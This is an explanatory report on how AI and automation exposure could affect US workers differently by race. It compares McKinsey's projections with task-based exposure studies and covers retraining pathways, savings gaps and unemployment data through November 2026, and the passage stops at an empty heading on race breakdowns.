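Black workers made up 27.2% of the postal workforce in 2019, according to WorkRise. Congress barred Black people from carrying the mail in 1802 and lifted the ban in 1865. The post office then became an important employer of Black Americans. It also discriminated against them, especially in the early 20th century, but civil service examinations gave Black applicants a way into steady jobs when many private employers would not consider them.

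Much of that concentration is recent. Black workers made up 15% of letter carriers in 1987 and 27% in 2016, the letter carriers' union NALC reports. The increase came long after the Civil Rights Act opened other jobs to Black workers, so earlier exclusion from those jobs cannot fully explain it. Pay probably helped. Mail sorters earn a median of $56,530 a year and mail carriers $57,490, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and neither job requires a college degree.

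## Why do other studies find White and Asian workers more exposed to AI?

Most exposure studies estimate how much of a job AI software could do or speed up. That share is highest in office and technical jobs, which White and Asian workers are more likely to hold. McKinsey projects how many workers employers will need, which also depends on robots, whether automation replaces workers or helps them, and growth in demand. White and Asian workers can therefore be more exposed to AI even if Black and Latino workers are more likely to need a new occupation.

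McKinsey's ranking by race could still turn out to be wrong if AI replaces office professionals before robots can replace packers and dishwashers.

### What the exposure studies found

In July 2023, the Pew Research Center estimated that 13% of Latino workers were in the jobs most exposed to AI and 34% were in the least exposed, compared with 19% and 23% of all workers. These early figures are now mainly of historical interest because Pew's researchers used their own judgment of what AI might do, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

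Data on how people actually use AI show a similar pattern. In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks and the effect on wages*, a working paper from the think tank Equitable Growth, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) analyzed which work tasks people brought to Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. White and especially Asian workers tended to be in more exposed occupations than Black and Latino workers. Asian workers stood out more than in Pew's study, although the two studies define racial groups slightly differently.

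The paper also compares pay with exposure to two kinds of chatbot use. In automating uses, a person hands the chatbot a whole task. In augmenting uses, the person works with it, for example to improve a draft. After adjusting for job content and workers' characteristics, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns estimate that an occupation's wages are 2.3% lower for each 1% increase in exposure to automating uses, and 2.5% higher for each 1% increase in exposure to augmenting uses. Those sizes are hard to believe, because they would mean that twice as much automating use goes with wages about 80% lower.

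The directions are more plausible. The ten occupations that leaned most toward augmentation paid an average of $55 an hour, while the ten that leaned most toward automation paid $33. This fits McKinsey's expectation that automation will replace low-paid workers more often than high-paid ones, but it does not show that AI changed anyone's pay, since low-paid jobs may have more routine tasks to hand over.

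Among people with low household incomes, White and Asian workers are also more exposed to AI. *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study, covered 48.9 million workers in households with less than 80% of their area's median income. About 6 million of them, or 12%, had highly exposed jobs, compared with 19% of other workers. Those 6 million were more likely to be White or Asian than lower-income workers overall. Half of them worked in office and administrative support, for example as secretaries or receptionists.

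In March 2026, Anthropic published *Labor market impacts of AI*, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose jobs had no measurable exposure. The share of White workers was 11 percentage points higher in the most exposed group, and the share of Asian workers was nearly double. The most exposed workers also earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed.

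These findings are not fully independent, because the San Francisco study uses Pew's classification of work activities and the other two studies both use conversations with Claude.

### How an exposure score is built

Researchers usually start with O*NET, a Labor Department database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They rate how far AI could do or speed up each task, then average the ratings, giving more weight to tasks that take more time or matter more to the job.

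The studies measured exposure differently. Pew's researchers rated the exposure of 41 broad work activities as high, medium or low. Kneebone and Holmes used those ratings to rank occupations and called the top quarter "highly exposed". Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns measured the share of all Claude conversations that concerned each task.

Anthropic measures a job's exposure by combining ratings of its tasks with data on how people use Claude. The ratings come from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which gave a task 1 if a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) could at least double the speed of the work by itself, 0.5 if it would need additional software to do so, and 0 if it could not. Anthropic counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough at work, and gives assistance half the weight of full automation. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, followed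 by customer service representatives, while dishwashers score zero.

The table applies the 2023 rating scale to two invented jobs, a budget analyst in an office and a hand packer in a warehouse.

| Job and task | Share of time | Rating | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget analyst** | | | |
| Writing reports | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Forecasting costs | 30% | 0.5 | 15% |
| Advising managers | 30% | 0 | 0% |
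| *Total* | | | *55%* |
| **Hand packer** | | | |
| Packing goods | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| Moving boxes | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| Recording shipments | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| *Total* | | | *10%* |

The analyst is more than five times as exposed as the packer. Anthropic gives assistance half weight, but even if the analyst used AI only as an assistant, the analyst's score would be about 28%, well above the packer's 10%.

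Exposure scores for physical work depend heavily on the method. Pew's researchers rated operating vehicles and machinery as highly exposed, but Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found no Claude conversations linked to it. A forklift driver could therefore score much higher in Pew's study than in theirs.

### How McKinsey's approach changes the result

McKinsey's method would treat the same two jobs differently. The numbers here are also invented.

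**McKinsey's projection includes robots.** Suppose employers use software for 55% of the analyst's hours, the same as the analyst's exposure score. Software also does the packer's record-keeping (10% of the packer's hours), and robots do half of the packing and moving (another 45%). Automation then covers 55% of the hours in both jobs.

**It separates displacement from augmentation.** An analyst who writes budget reports faster may have more time to advise managers, while a robot that packs boxes mostly reduces the need for packers. If displacement makes up 20% of the analyst's automated hours and 60% of the packer's, employers need 11% less of the analyst's work and 33% less of the packer's.

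**McKinsey's projection includes growth in demand.** Suppose demand grows by 15% for budget analysis and 10% for packing. The number of analyst jobs then rises by 2% (0.89 × 1.15 = 1.02), while packer jobs fall by 26% (0.67 × 1.10 = 0.74).

| | Budget analyst | Hand packer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to language models | 55% | 10% |
| Hours automated, including by robots | 55% | 55% |
| Hours displaced | 11% | 33% |
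| Growth in demand | 15% | 10% |
| Change in jobs | +2% | −26% |

The analyst has a higher exposure score than the packer, but only packers would have to look for a new occupation. The two jobs score equally if the measure includes robots, and the packer scores higher if it counts displacement separately from augmentation. Whether each occupation shrinks then depends on growth.

Kneebone and Holmes count a task as exposed whether AI would aid the worker or replace them, and they leave out AI combined with advanced robotics. Anthropic's half weight partly distinguishes aid from replacement, but its measure covers only what people do with a language model. None of the exposure scores includes growth in demand.

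### How much of the difference is due to education?

Exposed jobs often require a degree. In the Equitable Growth analysis, 30% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree had highly exposed jobs. In Pew's study, only about 3% of workers who had not finished high school had such jobs. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns also found that exposure rose with education among White, Black, Latino and Asian workers alike.

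In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) tested whether education explains the racial pattern. They used language models to split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 "micro-actions", the small steps that make up a task. A plumber fixing a burst pipe, for instance, reassures the customer, finds the leak and cuts out the damaged section. Gao and Huang classified each step by the kind of ability it requires, then placed occupations on a scale from hands-on physical work to language work, which is the most exposed to current AI.

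White workers made up 66% of workers at the language end of the scale and 51% at the physical end. Asian workers made up 9% and 5%, and Latino workers 12% and 25%.

Gao and Huang then held constant the educational preparation each occupation requires. The correlation between an occupation's position on the scale and its share of White workers fell to 0.06, and the correlation for Black workers was 0.07, both close to zero. The correlations for Asian and Latino workers fell to about half their original strength, 0.26 and −0.20.

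Education therefore seems to account for nearly all of the association for White and Black workers, but only about half for Asian and Latino workers. The rest probably reflects which jobs people hold at a given level of preparation. Asian workers are heavily concentrated in computing, for example, and Latino workers in construction.

Gao and Huang used the preparation an occupation normally requires, not each worker's own schooling, so their result does not show that a Black graduate and a White graduate are equally exposed. If a graduate works as a cashier because employers turned them down for office jobs, the analysis treats them like any other cashier. The micro-actions also come from language models, not from watching people work. When three people independently checked a sample, the automatic labels matched their majority view 74% of the time, which is good enough to compare broad groups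 of occupations but not to judge individual steps.

Differences in education could help explain both the exposure findings and McKinsey's. Jobs that require a degree tend to involve more writing and analysis, which makes them more exposed to AI. They also tend to involve more judgment and responsibility, so McKinsey expects automation to be more likely to help workers in these jobs than to replace them. A group with a larger share of graduates can therefore be more exposed but less likely to be displaced.

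### Does it matter whose AI use researchers count?

Measures based on AI conversations cover only people who use a particular product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared the users of several AI products with the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment but accounted for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer service in February 2026. Transportation and material moving, which includes hand packers, makes up 8.9% of employment but accounted for 0.2% of conversations.

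Yin and Ogut found that occupations with many Black workers were underrepresented among Claude's users, but having few conversations with Claude does not necessarily mean an occupation has low exposure to AI. A packer may have no reason to use a chatbot at work, or no access to one, and a worker whom software has already replaced no longer appears in the data.

Yin and Ogut also estimated how employment changed after 2022 for workers in more exposed occupations, using a federal survey with 13.1 million responses from 2015 to 2024. They repeated the analysis with exposure scores from different sources. The table shows the change in the employment rate, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, which is a typical difference between occupations. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically different from zero at the 5% level. Yin and Ogut do not give separate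 results for Asian workers.

| Source of the exposure scores | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer use | −0.54* | −0.23* | −0.18* |
| Claude, business use | −0.24 | −0.17* | −0.16* |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.40* | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Anthropic's combined measure | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Combined measure, adjusted to match the workforce | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.03 |

The fall in employment is three times as large for Black workers as for White workers with scores from Claude's consumer service, but there is almost no difference between the two groups with Anthropic's combined measure. The estimate for Black workers is nearly nine times as large with the consumer scores as with the combined measure.

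The larger estimates do not depend on the pandemic, since the figures for Black workers are still −0.49 with Claude's consumer data and −0.35 with Copilot's when data from 2020 and 2021 are excluded. But with most of the measures, employment in exposed occupations was already on a different path before 2022, so AI may not have caused the later differences. This analysis compares what happened to workers of different races at a given level of exposure, while the other exposure studies measure which group was more exposed.

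The choice of data also changes which jobs look most exposed. Anthropic's combined measure puts statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries near the top. After Yin and Ogut adjusted it to match the workforce, the top occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Black and Latino workers are overrepresented among customer service representatives and cashiers, so the adjustment probably narrows the racial difference in exposure. However, the adjusted ranking partly reflects how many people hold each job, so it is a better guide to where large numbers of exposed workers are than to how exposed each of them is.

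The difference could affect who gets help. Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund that allocated money based on Claude usage. About $3.9 billion went to occupations with above-average pay and many graduates. When they adjusted the ranking to match the workforce, that money moved toward middle-wage occupations.

### Which findings are compatible?

The finding that White and Asian workers are more exposed to AI software is compatible with McKinsey's projection. McKinsey's figures appear to show the same ranking when robots are left out.

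This rough illustration again assumes that employers automate 55% of hours in every racial group, and that robots do a third of the hours of physical work. Latino workers do the most physical work, so robots account for more of their automated hours and software for fewer. The table also applies McKinsey's displaced share for each group.

| Share of all hours | Latino | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
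| Automated by robots | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| Automated by software | 42% | 43% | 46% |
| Displaced by robots and software | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| Displaced by software alone | 17% | 17% | 17% |

White workers have the most hours automated by software, which is consistent with the exposure studies, but Latino and Black workers have the most hours displaced once robots are included.

The two approaches also overlap on some jobs. Customer service representatives have the second-highest score on Anthropic's measure, and they do the kind of routine work McKinsey expects automation to displace. Office and administrative support is the most common field among the highly exposed workers in the San Francisco study, and McKinsey expects that field to lose the most jobs. But Black, Latino and White workers are about equally likely to work in it, so losses there would contribute little to a racial gap.

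The findings conflict if people treat exposure scores as forecasts of job loss, because they then disagree about which workers will need a new occupation by 2035. Dishwashers, for example, score zero on Anthropic's measure, while McKinsey probably has them among the occupations with the steepest declines. Both can be right if the score describes what chatbots do now and the projection describes what robots will do by 2035.

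McKinsey's ranking relies on two assumptions that could fail. One is that robots will take over a substantial amount of physical work by 2035. The last row of the table suggests that the racial gap in displaced hours would disappear if robots took over none.

The other is that AI will mostly help professionals rather than replace them. If there were no robots and the displaced share for White workers rose from 37% to 41%, the same as for Latino workers, displacement would reach 19% of White workers' hours and 17% of Latino workers' hours, reversing McKinsey's order. Asian workers might be affected even more than White workers, since they hold about 40% of software developer jobs. Faster growth in demand for professional work could still keep some of these workers from having to change occupations.

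Exposure rankings have reversed before. Gao and Huang compared recent scores with estimates that the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published in 2013. Hands-on work with tools scored 0.70 out of 1 in 2013 but only 0.09 on the 2023 language-model ratings, while planning and design rose from 0.29 to 0.50. Part of the change comes from how exposure was defined, because only the 2013 estimates included mobile robots. Whether robots are included is also one of the main differences between McKinsey's projection and today's exposure studies.

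Gao and Huang describe an occupation's exposure at a given time as a sum over four kinds of work: language, perception, physical handling, and work that depends on a human being.

exposure = sum of (share of the work × AI's capability × tolerance for risk)

AI's capabilities can change faster than the mix of work in an occupation. Between 2013 and 2026, AI improved much more at language than at handling physical objects, which moved office work up the exposure ranking. If robots now improve faster than language models, packers and dishwashers would move back up, and the exposure of Black and Latino workers would rise again.

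## How hard would it be for these workers to change occupation?

Most of these workers would find it hard to change occupation. McKinsey estimates that only about 14% of the workers who need a new occupation could move into a growing one with little retraining and no pay cut. Almost half would face large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credential requirements.

It is less clear that changing occupation would be harder for Black and Latino workers than for White workers in similarly paid jobs. The press coverage suggests that fewer Black and Latino workers could move to another occupation, but the figures it cites are broken down by wage, not race. There is stronger evidence that they have less money to live on while they retrain or look for work.

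### How McKinsey grades a move

Ramírez and colleagues call a possible move from one occupation to another a *pathway*. They judge each pathway by four tests:

- whether employers will need more people in the new occupation
- what share of the skills it requires the worker already has
- whether the worker would earn at least as much as before
- how long it takes to get any credential that the law requires

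A *direct* pathway leads to a growing occupation with limited retraining and no loss of income. A *winding* pathway requires more new skills or a pay cut. An *unpaved* pathway involves large skill gaps, lower pay or additional credentials. The last two categories overlap, since a pay cut can make a pathway either winding or unpaved. Neely (2026), in *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, cites a secondhand summary of the study that puts training at under six months for a direct pathway and up to two years for a winding one.

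Catlin describes three possible moves:

| Move | Skills the worker already has | Pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant to project manager | 58% | Much higher | Many employers want a degree and a professional certificate |
| Packager to production fabrication | 52% | Higher | Mechanical assembly, drilling and other new skills |
| Dishwasher to home health aide | 20% | Usually low | Patient care skills and a month of instruction |

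The skill figures do not measure how long the missing skills take to learn. The dishwasher lacks 80% of the skills a home health aide needs but could qualify in a month. The administrative assistant already has more than half of a project manager's skills but might need several years to get a degree.

No law requires project managers to have a degree, so the time test would not count the years spent earning one. Ramírez and colleagues recognize employers' preferences as a barrier that can make a pathway worse or block it. But a pathway that looks good on the four tests alone could still be closed to someone without a degree.

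### An example: moving into healthcare

McKinsey expects healthcare to be one of the main fields of growth. Whether moving into healthcare is a good choice depends heavily on the job a worker is leaving. The median annual wage is about $31,200 for cashiers and $56,530 for postal mail sorters. The table uses federal figures to compare 2024 pay and projected growth in three healthcare jobs they might enter.

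| New job | Median pay | Job growth, 2024–2034 | Minimum training | Pay change for a cashier | Pay change for a mail sorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home health aide | $34,900 | 17% | 75 hours | +12% | −38% |
| Nursing assistant | $39,500 | 2% | 75 hours and an exam | +27% | −30% |
| Licensed practical nurse | $62,300 | 3% | About a year and an exam | +100% | +10% |

The pay and growth figures for home health aides include personal care aides. The 75 hours are the federal minimum for aides at home health agencies that take Medicare and for nursing assistants at nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid. Some states require more.

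A move from cashier to home health aide would pass three of the four tests, because demand is growing, the pay is better and the required training is short. The likely problem is skill overlap. If cashiers had only about as many of the necessary skills as dishwashers do, the pathway would probably not count as direct.

A mail sorter who made the same move would lose more than a third of their pay, and becoming a nursing assistant would also mean a pay cut. Practical nursing would pay slightly more than mail sorting, but they would first have to complete a course and pass a licensing exam.

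The year of training is also a better investment for the cashier. A cashier who stopped working to study would give up about $31,000 and then earn about $31,000 a year more, recovering the lost wages in a year. A mail sorter would give up $56,500 to earn about $5,800 a year more, and would need almost ten years to recover the lost wages. Tuition would add to the cost for both. Training makes more financial sense for a mail sorter who has already lost the job and has no other that pays as well.

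Some mail sorters whose jobs disappear would not have to make this choice. Union contracts protect many longer-serving postal workers from layoffs, so the Postal Service could reduce the number of sorters partly through retirements and transfers.

### How many workers have a direct pathway?

If 14% of the 11 million workers who may need a new occupation have a direct pathway, that is about 1.5 million people. Neely puts the share with an unpaved pathway at 45%, or about 5 million. The remaining 41%, about 4.5 million, are in between.

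Direct pathways are much more common among well-paid workers. Gioino reported that about 10% of workers earning less than $38,000 a year have one, compared with almost 40% of those in the top wage bracket.

The pay test is unlikely to explain this difference. Someone earning $30,000 can take many jobs without a pay cut, and most of the growing jobs are in the upper part of the wage scale. It is more likely that low-paid workers fail the tests for skills and credentials. Even if they pass, the new job may not leave them much better off. Catlin notes that 92% of healthcare support jobs are in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale.

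Estrada reported that the law requires a credential for 38% of growing jobs and that employers prefer one for another 47%. Employers' preferences therefore account for more than half of the roughly 85% of growing jobs where a credential is required or preferred.

Location is another obstacle. Gioino reported that about 76% of growing jobs can't be done remotely, including jobs in hospitals, on construction sites and in data centers. A laid-off office clerk whose local hospital isn't hiring may have to commute a long way or move. Moving is harder for someone who depends on relatives for childcare or can't afford a deposit on a new apartment.

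### Do fewer Black and Latino workers have a way out?

According to the summary of Gioino's November article, fewer Black and Latino workers "have a clear path out". But the article gives pathway figures only for low-paid and high-paid workers, and EconoTimes, which also covered the McKinsey report, gives none. The claim about race is therefore an inference from pay, because Black and Latino workers earn less on average and low-paid workers have fewer direct pathways.

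The inference is reasonable, but the racial gap it implies is probably small. Most of the people who would need a new occupation are low-paid, whatever their race. Suppose that 80% of the Black and Latino workers in this position earn less than $38,000, compared with 70% of everyone else. Suppose also that 10% of the workers below that line have a direct pathway and 25% of those above it do:

Black and Latino workers: 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 25% = 13%

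Other workers: 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 25% = 14.5%

The overall average is 14%, the same as McKinsey's, and the gap is only 1.5 percentage points. Even if every Black and Latino worker who needed a new occupation earned less than $38,000, 10% of them would have a direct pathway, compared with about 16% of the others.

In this example, how often workers need to change occupation matters more than whether they have a direct pathway. McKinsey's projection implies that about 79 of every 1,000 Black and Latino workers would need a new occupation, compared with 66 of every 1,000 White workers. With the pathway shares above, 69 Black and Latino workers and 56 White workers per 1,000 would need to move without a direct pathway. The difference, calculated before rounding, is about 12 per 1,000, and it would still be about 11 if pathways were equally good for every group.

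This calculation assumes that race affects pathways only through pay. The true gap could be larger if, for example, Black workers at a given wage are less likely to have the credentials that growing occupations require or to live near the new jobs. Criminal records may also matter, because many states bar people with certain convictions from healthcare jobs and Black Americans are more likely to have a record. On the other hand, average pathways for high earners may not describe this group well, since a mail sorter's relatively high pay does not make it easy to find an equally good job.

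### How fast would people have to move?

McKinsey projects 770,000 moves into a different field each year, which is 3.6 times the historical average and would involve about one in 200 employees. If Black and Latino workers make up the same share of these moves as they do of all transitions, about 270,000 Black and Latino workers would change fields every year.

The US labor market has recently handled a similar number of occupation changes. About 788,000 workers a year made such moves between 2019 and 2022, and the McKinsey study notes that this did no lasting damage, according to Gioino.

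The pandemic-era moves are only partly reassuring, though. Catlin points out that the surge lasted a year or two, while the one McKinsey projects would last at least a decade. Three years of moves at the pandemic rate of 788,000 a year come to about 2.4 million, compared with the 7.7 million projected over the ten years to 2035. Many people also changed jobs in 2021 and 2022 because employers were short of staff and offered higher wages, which gave them more choice than workers have when their occupation is shrinking.

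Gioino also reported that Americans switch employers less than they did around 2000, although the pandemic briefly interrupted the decline. The 770,000 figure is an average, and more of the moves would come in the early 2030s if employers adopt automation slowly at first and faster later.

### Who could cope with losing a job?

McKinsey's pathways describe the route from one occupation to another, and *adaptive capacity* is a worker's means of getting through the change. Brookings reported in January 2026 that 6.1 million US workers, about 86% of them women, work in jobs that are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt.

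The estimate comes from Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They scored 356 occupations on four things:

- workers' typical savings and other liquid wealth, minus unsecured debt
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, giving more weight to large and growing ones
- how many jobs there are per square mile where its workers live
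- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

Each measure has equal weight. The final score ranks occupations from 0 to 100, so a score of 22 means the average worker in an occupation has more adaptive capacity than 22% of US workers.

General office clerks score 22, medical secretaries 23, and other secretaries and administrative assistants 14. These three occupations employ about 5 million people, more than 80% of the 6.1 million. Marketing managers score 100 and information security analysts 97, although their jobs are also highly exposed to AI.

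Manning and Aguirre review earlier research on how age and the skill demands of a new job affect displaced workers. In one US study, workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work after losing a job than those aged 35 to 44. In another study, displaced workers who moved into jobs that demanded more skill were earning as much within seven years as they would have if they hadn't been displaced, but those who moved into less demanding jobs never caught up. A mail sorter who takes the first available care job might therefore lose earnings permanently, even though the move is quick.

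The count of 6.1 million depends on the method. In another version of the paper, a chapter in a book on the economics of AI, Manning and Aguirre cover 300 occupations and count only 3.3 million highly exposed workers with low adaptive capacity. In both versions, these workers are mainly in clerical and administrative jobs.

Brookings gives the share of women but no breakdown by race. The occupations it counts do not suggest a large Black or Latino majority. General secretaries, for example, are less likely than the average worker to be Black or Latino. But the count leaves out many of the workers who account for McKinsey's projection, because it includes only occupations that are highly exposed to language models. Hand packers and dishwashers would be excluded even if they had little savings.

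The scores can also hide racial differences within an occupation. A Black secretary and a White secretary get the same score because the score uses the typical savings of all secretaries. If Black secretaries have less saved, the score overstates how well they could cope.

Both Brookings and the paper warn that most of the underlying evidence comes from fairly isolated job losses. A laid-off secretary can often find another secretarial job when only one company is cutting staff. If AI reduces demand for secretaries, clerks and receptionists at the same time, transferable skills may help less than in the past.

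### What happens to people who lose their jobs?

Every two years, a federal survey asks people whether they have recently lost a job for reasons such as their workplace closing or their position being abolished. The main results cover workers who had held the job for at least three years. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million such workers lost jobs, and 66.1% of them had work in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026). The share was 70% in January 2020, before the pandemic, according to the bureau's *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed* (2020).

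The 3.3 million job losses average 1.1 million a year, the same annual average as McKinsey's 11 million transitions. If every transition began with the loss of a job held for at least three years, and these losses were added to the existing ones, the annual total would double. The real increase would be smaller, because some people would change occupation without being laid off and others would have held their jobs for less than three years.

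Results by race from January 2014 show a clear gap, although they are old and describe a weaker labor market than today's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at people who had lost long-held jobs between 2011 and 2013:

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a job | 62.2% | 54.6% | 58.7% |
| Looking for work | 20.1% | 30.6% | 15.1% |
| Neither working nor looking | 17.6% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

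Black workers were less likely than White workers to have found a job, even though fewer of them had stopped looking. Among those working or looking for work, 76% of White workers had a job, compared with 64% of Black workers and 80% of Asian workers.

The figures do not show why, because they don't compare people with the same schooling, occupation or location. They also don't show whether the new job was in a different occupation or paid as well as the old one.

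Brown reported in the *North Dallas Gazette* on a Brookings study of job losses between 1989 and 2019. The study found that Black workers were, on average, 67% more likely to be displaced than White workers, but that the loss of earnings was similarly large and persistent across the groups studied.

That 67% and the 20% McKinsey projects measure different things. McKinsey's projection covers only people who would need a different occupation, and it derives the racial gap from the jobs they hold. Job losses also depend on which companies struggle, who has the least seniority and whom managers choose to lay off. If racial differences in those factors continue, the racial gap in AI-related layoffs could be wider than the gap in occupation changes.

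### Savings, hiring and promotion

Losing the same amount of earnings is harder on a household with less savings. In 2024, 60.3% of White adults had enough savings to cover three months of expenses, compared with 41.4% of Black adults and 44.1% of Hispanic adults, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Financial disparities will deepen economic insecurity for Black and Hispanic households*. The gap between White and Black adults narrowed only slightly, from 21.1 percentage points in 2019 to 18.9 in 2024.

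Three months of savings would cover the training for a home health aide but not a year of nursing school. Even a short course can be too expensive for someone who has to stop working to take it. Catlin observes that a worker with little saved or a child to support may sensibly turn down training that would pay off over ten years. Savings also give people time to look for a suitable job instead of taking the first one they find, though the research Manning and Aguirre review finds little evidence that this leads to higher wages.

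Workers who finish their training still have to get hired. In a more recent version of the résumé experiments, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs to large US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively White names. Under McKinsey's four tests, two such applicants with the same skills and previous job would have the same pathway.

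Qualifications don't always lead to promotion either. In Workshift's *AI May Narrow Gateways to the Middle Class for Black Workers*, Michael Collins of Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that works on employment and training, says Black workers who learn new skills too often still fail to advance into high-wage jobs in growing industries. This is his expert judgment and isn't based on a measurement.

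AI could also reduce the number of better jobs within reach. Workshift notes that generative AI threatens entry-level coding and supervisory posts in offices and factories, which have helped some workers advance. Workshift's *AI Won't Just Disrupt Jobs, It'll Disrupt Mobility* describes a similar warning from researchers at Brookings Metro and the nonprofit Opportunity@Work, who fear that AI will break up the sequences of jobs through which people raise their pay. An office clerk might keep working for the next decade without needing a new occupation, but still lose the chance to become an office supervisor.

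## Is a racial gap from AI visible in employment data yet?

A racial gap from AI is not yet visible in employment data. In November 2026, Black unemployment was 2.9 percentage points higher than White unemployment, the same gap as in 2022, before generative AI was in wide use. The clearest sign that AI may be affecting jobs is weak hiring of young workers in office and technical occupations, but the researchers who measured it did not break their results down by race.

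This is only weak evidence against McKinsey's projection, because the extra job changes it projects among Black and Latino workers would be too few to stand out in unemployment rates.

### Unemployment and employment by race

The November figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on December 4. The figures for 2022 and 2024 are annual averages.

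| Unemployment rate | All | White | Black | Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.6% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| November 2025 | 4.5% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The gap between Latino and White workers was 1.0 percentage point in November 2026, about the same as in 2022.

Black unemployment varied widely between these dates. It fell to a record low of just under 5% in April 2023 and was above 8% by November 2025. Carrillo (2026), in *September's weak jobs report shows widening strain on Black workers*, reported that it then dropped to 6% in August 2026 and jumped to 7% in September. Some of this movement is chance, because the rates come from a household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described even a rise in the Asian rate from 2.8% to 3.5% in November 2026 as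 "little or no change".

Black unemployment has fallen since late 2025 because fewer Black people are looking for work, not because a larger share have jobs. The share of Black people aged 16 and over with a job was 58.6% in November 2025 and 58.2% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment-Population Ratio* (2026). Seasonal adjustment would probably lower the October figure slightly. Asante-Muhammad (2026), in *Black Unemployment Is Falling, But the Racial Economic Divide Continues*, also pointed to the shrinking labor force.

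Between 2024 and October 2026, the share of people with a job fell by similar amounts for White people (from 60.0% to 59.1%) and Black people (from 59.2% to 58.2%). It rose from 62.7% to 63.5% for Asian people. The Latino share was the highest in October 2026, at 65.0%, partly because the Latino population is younger.

About half of the White decline may be a statistical artifact. The White share fell by half a point in January 2026, when the bureau introduced its annual population estimates. The new estimates lowered the count of White people aged 16 and over by more than 5 million.

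### Why the unemployment gap is not evidence about AI

Black unemployment was about twice the White rate long before modern AI. In 1972 the rates were 10.4% and 5.1%, and in 2010, after the financial crisis, they were 16.0% and 8.7%. In November 2026 the Black rate was 1.8 times the White rate.

Black unemployment also tends to rise early when the economy slows. The economists Kenneth Couch and Robert Fairlie found in *Last Hired, First Fired?* (2010) that Black men were more likely than White men to lose their jobs as the economy weakened. In the last months of 2007, for example, Black unemployment rose by more than a percentage point while White unemployment barely moved. Similarly, between May and November 2025, Black unemployment rose by 2.3 points while overall unemployment rose by 0.4 points, AfroTech reported.

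Federal job cuts are another possible cause of the 2025 rise. About 18% of federal employees were Black before the cuts, compared with 12.7% of all workers. Federal employment fell by about 271,000 between January and November 2025. If Black employees lost their jobs at the same rate as others, about 49,000 Black workers lost federal jobs. That is 0.2% of the Black labor force, so even if all had stayed unemployed, they would account for only about a tenth of the rise. Cuts at federal contractors may have added to the rise, but most of it must have other causes.

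The gap could stay the same even if AI is widening it, because something else, such as strong demand for care workers, could be narrowing it at the same time. To separate AI's effect from other causes, researchers have to compare workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI.

### What payroll records show about young workers

The best evidence of this kind comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by three Stanford economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to language models, then compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

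Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, or 19% below

The often-quoted 19% is therefore a shortfall compared with other young workers, not a fall of 19%. The shortfall had grown from 15% in July 2025.

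Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job displacement. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, and those already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. This supports McKinsey's distinction between displacement and augmentation, although the evidence covers only language models, not robots.

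It is less certain that AI caused the decline, or that the decline is as large nationwide. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrank to 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees. Employment trends in more and less exposed occupations had also differed during the pandemic.

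Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, too small to rule out chance. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services and differed most for education, health and public administration. The payroll sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy.

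### Does any study break the results down by race?

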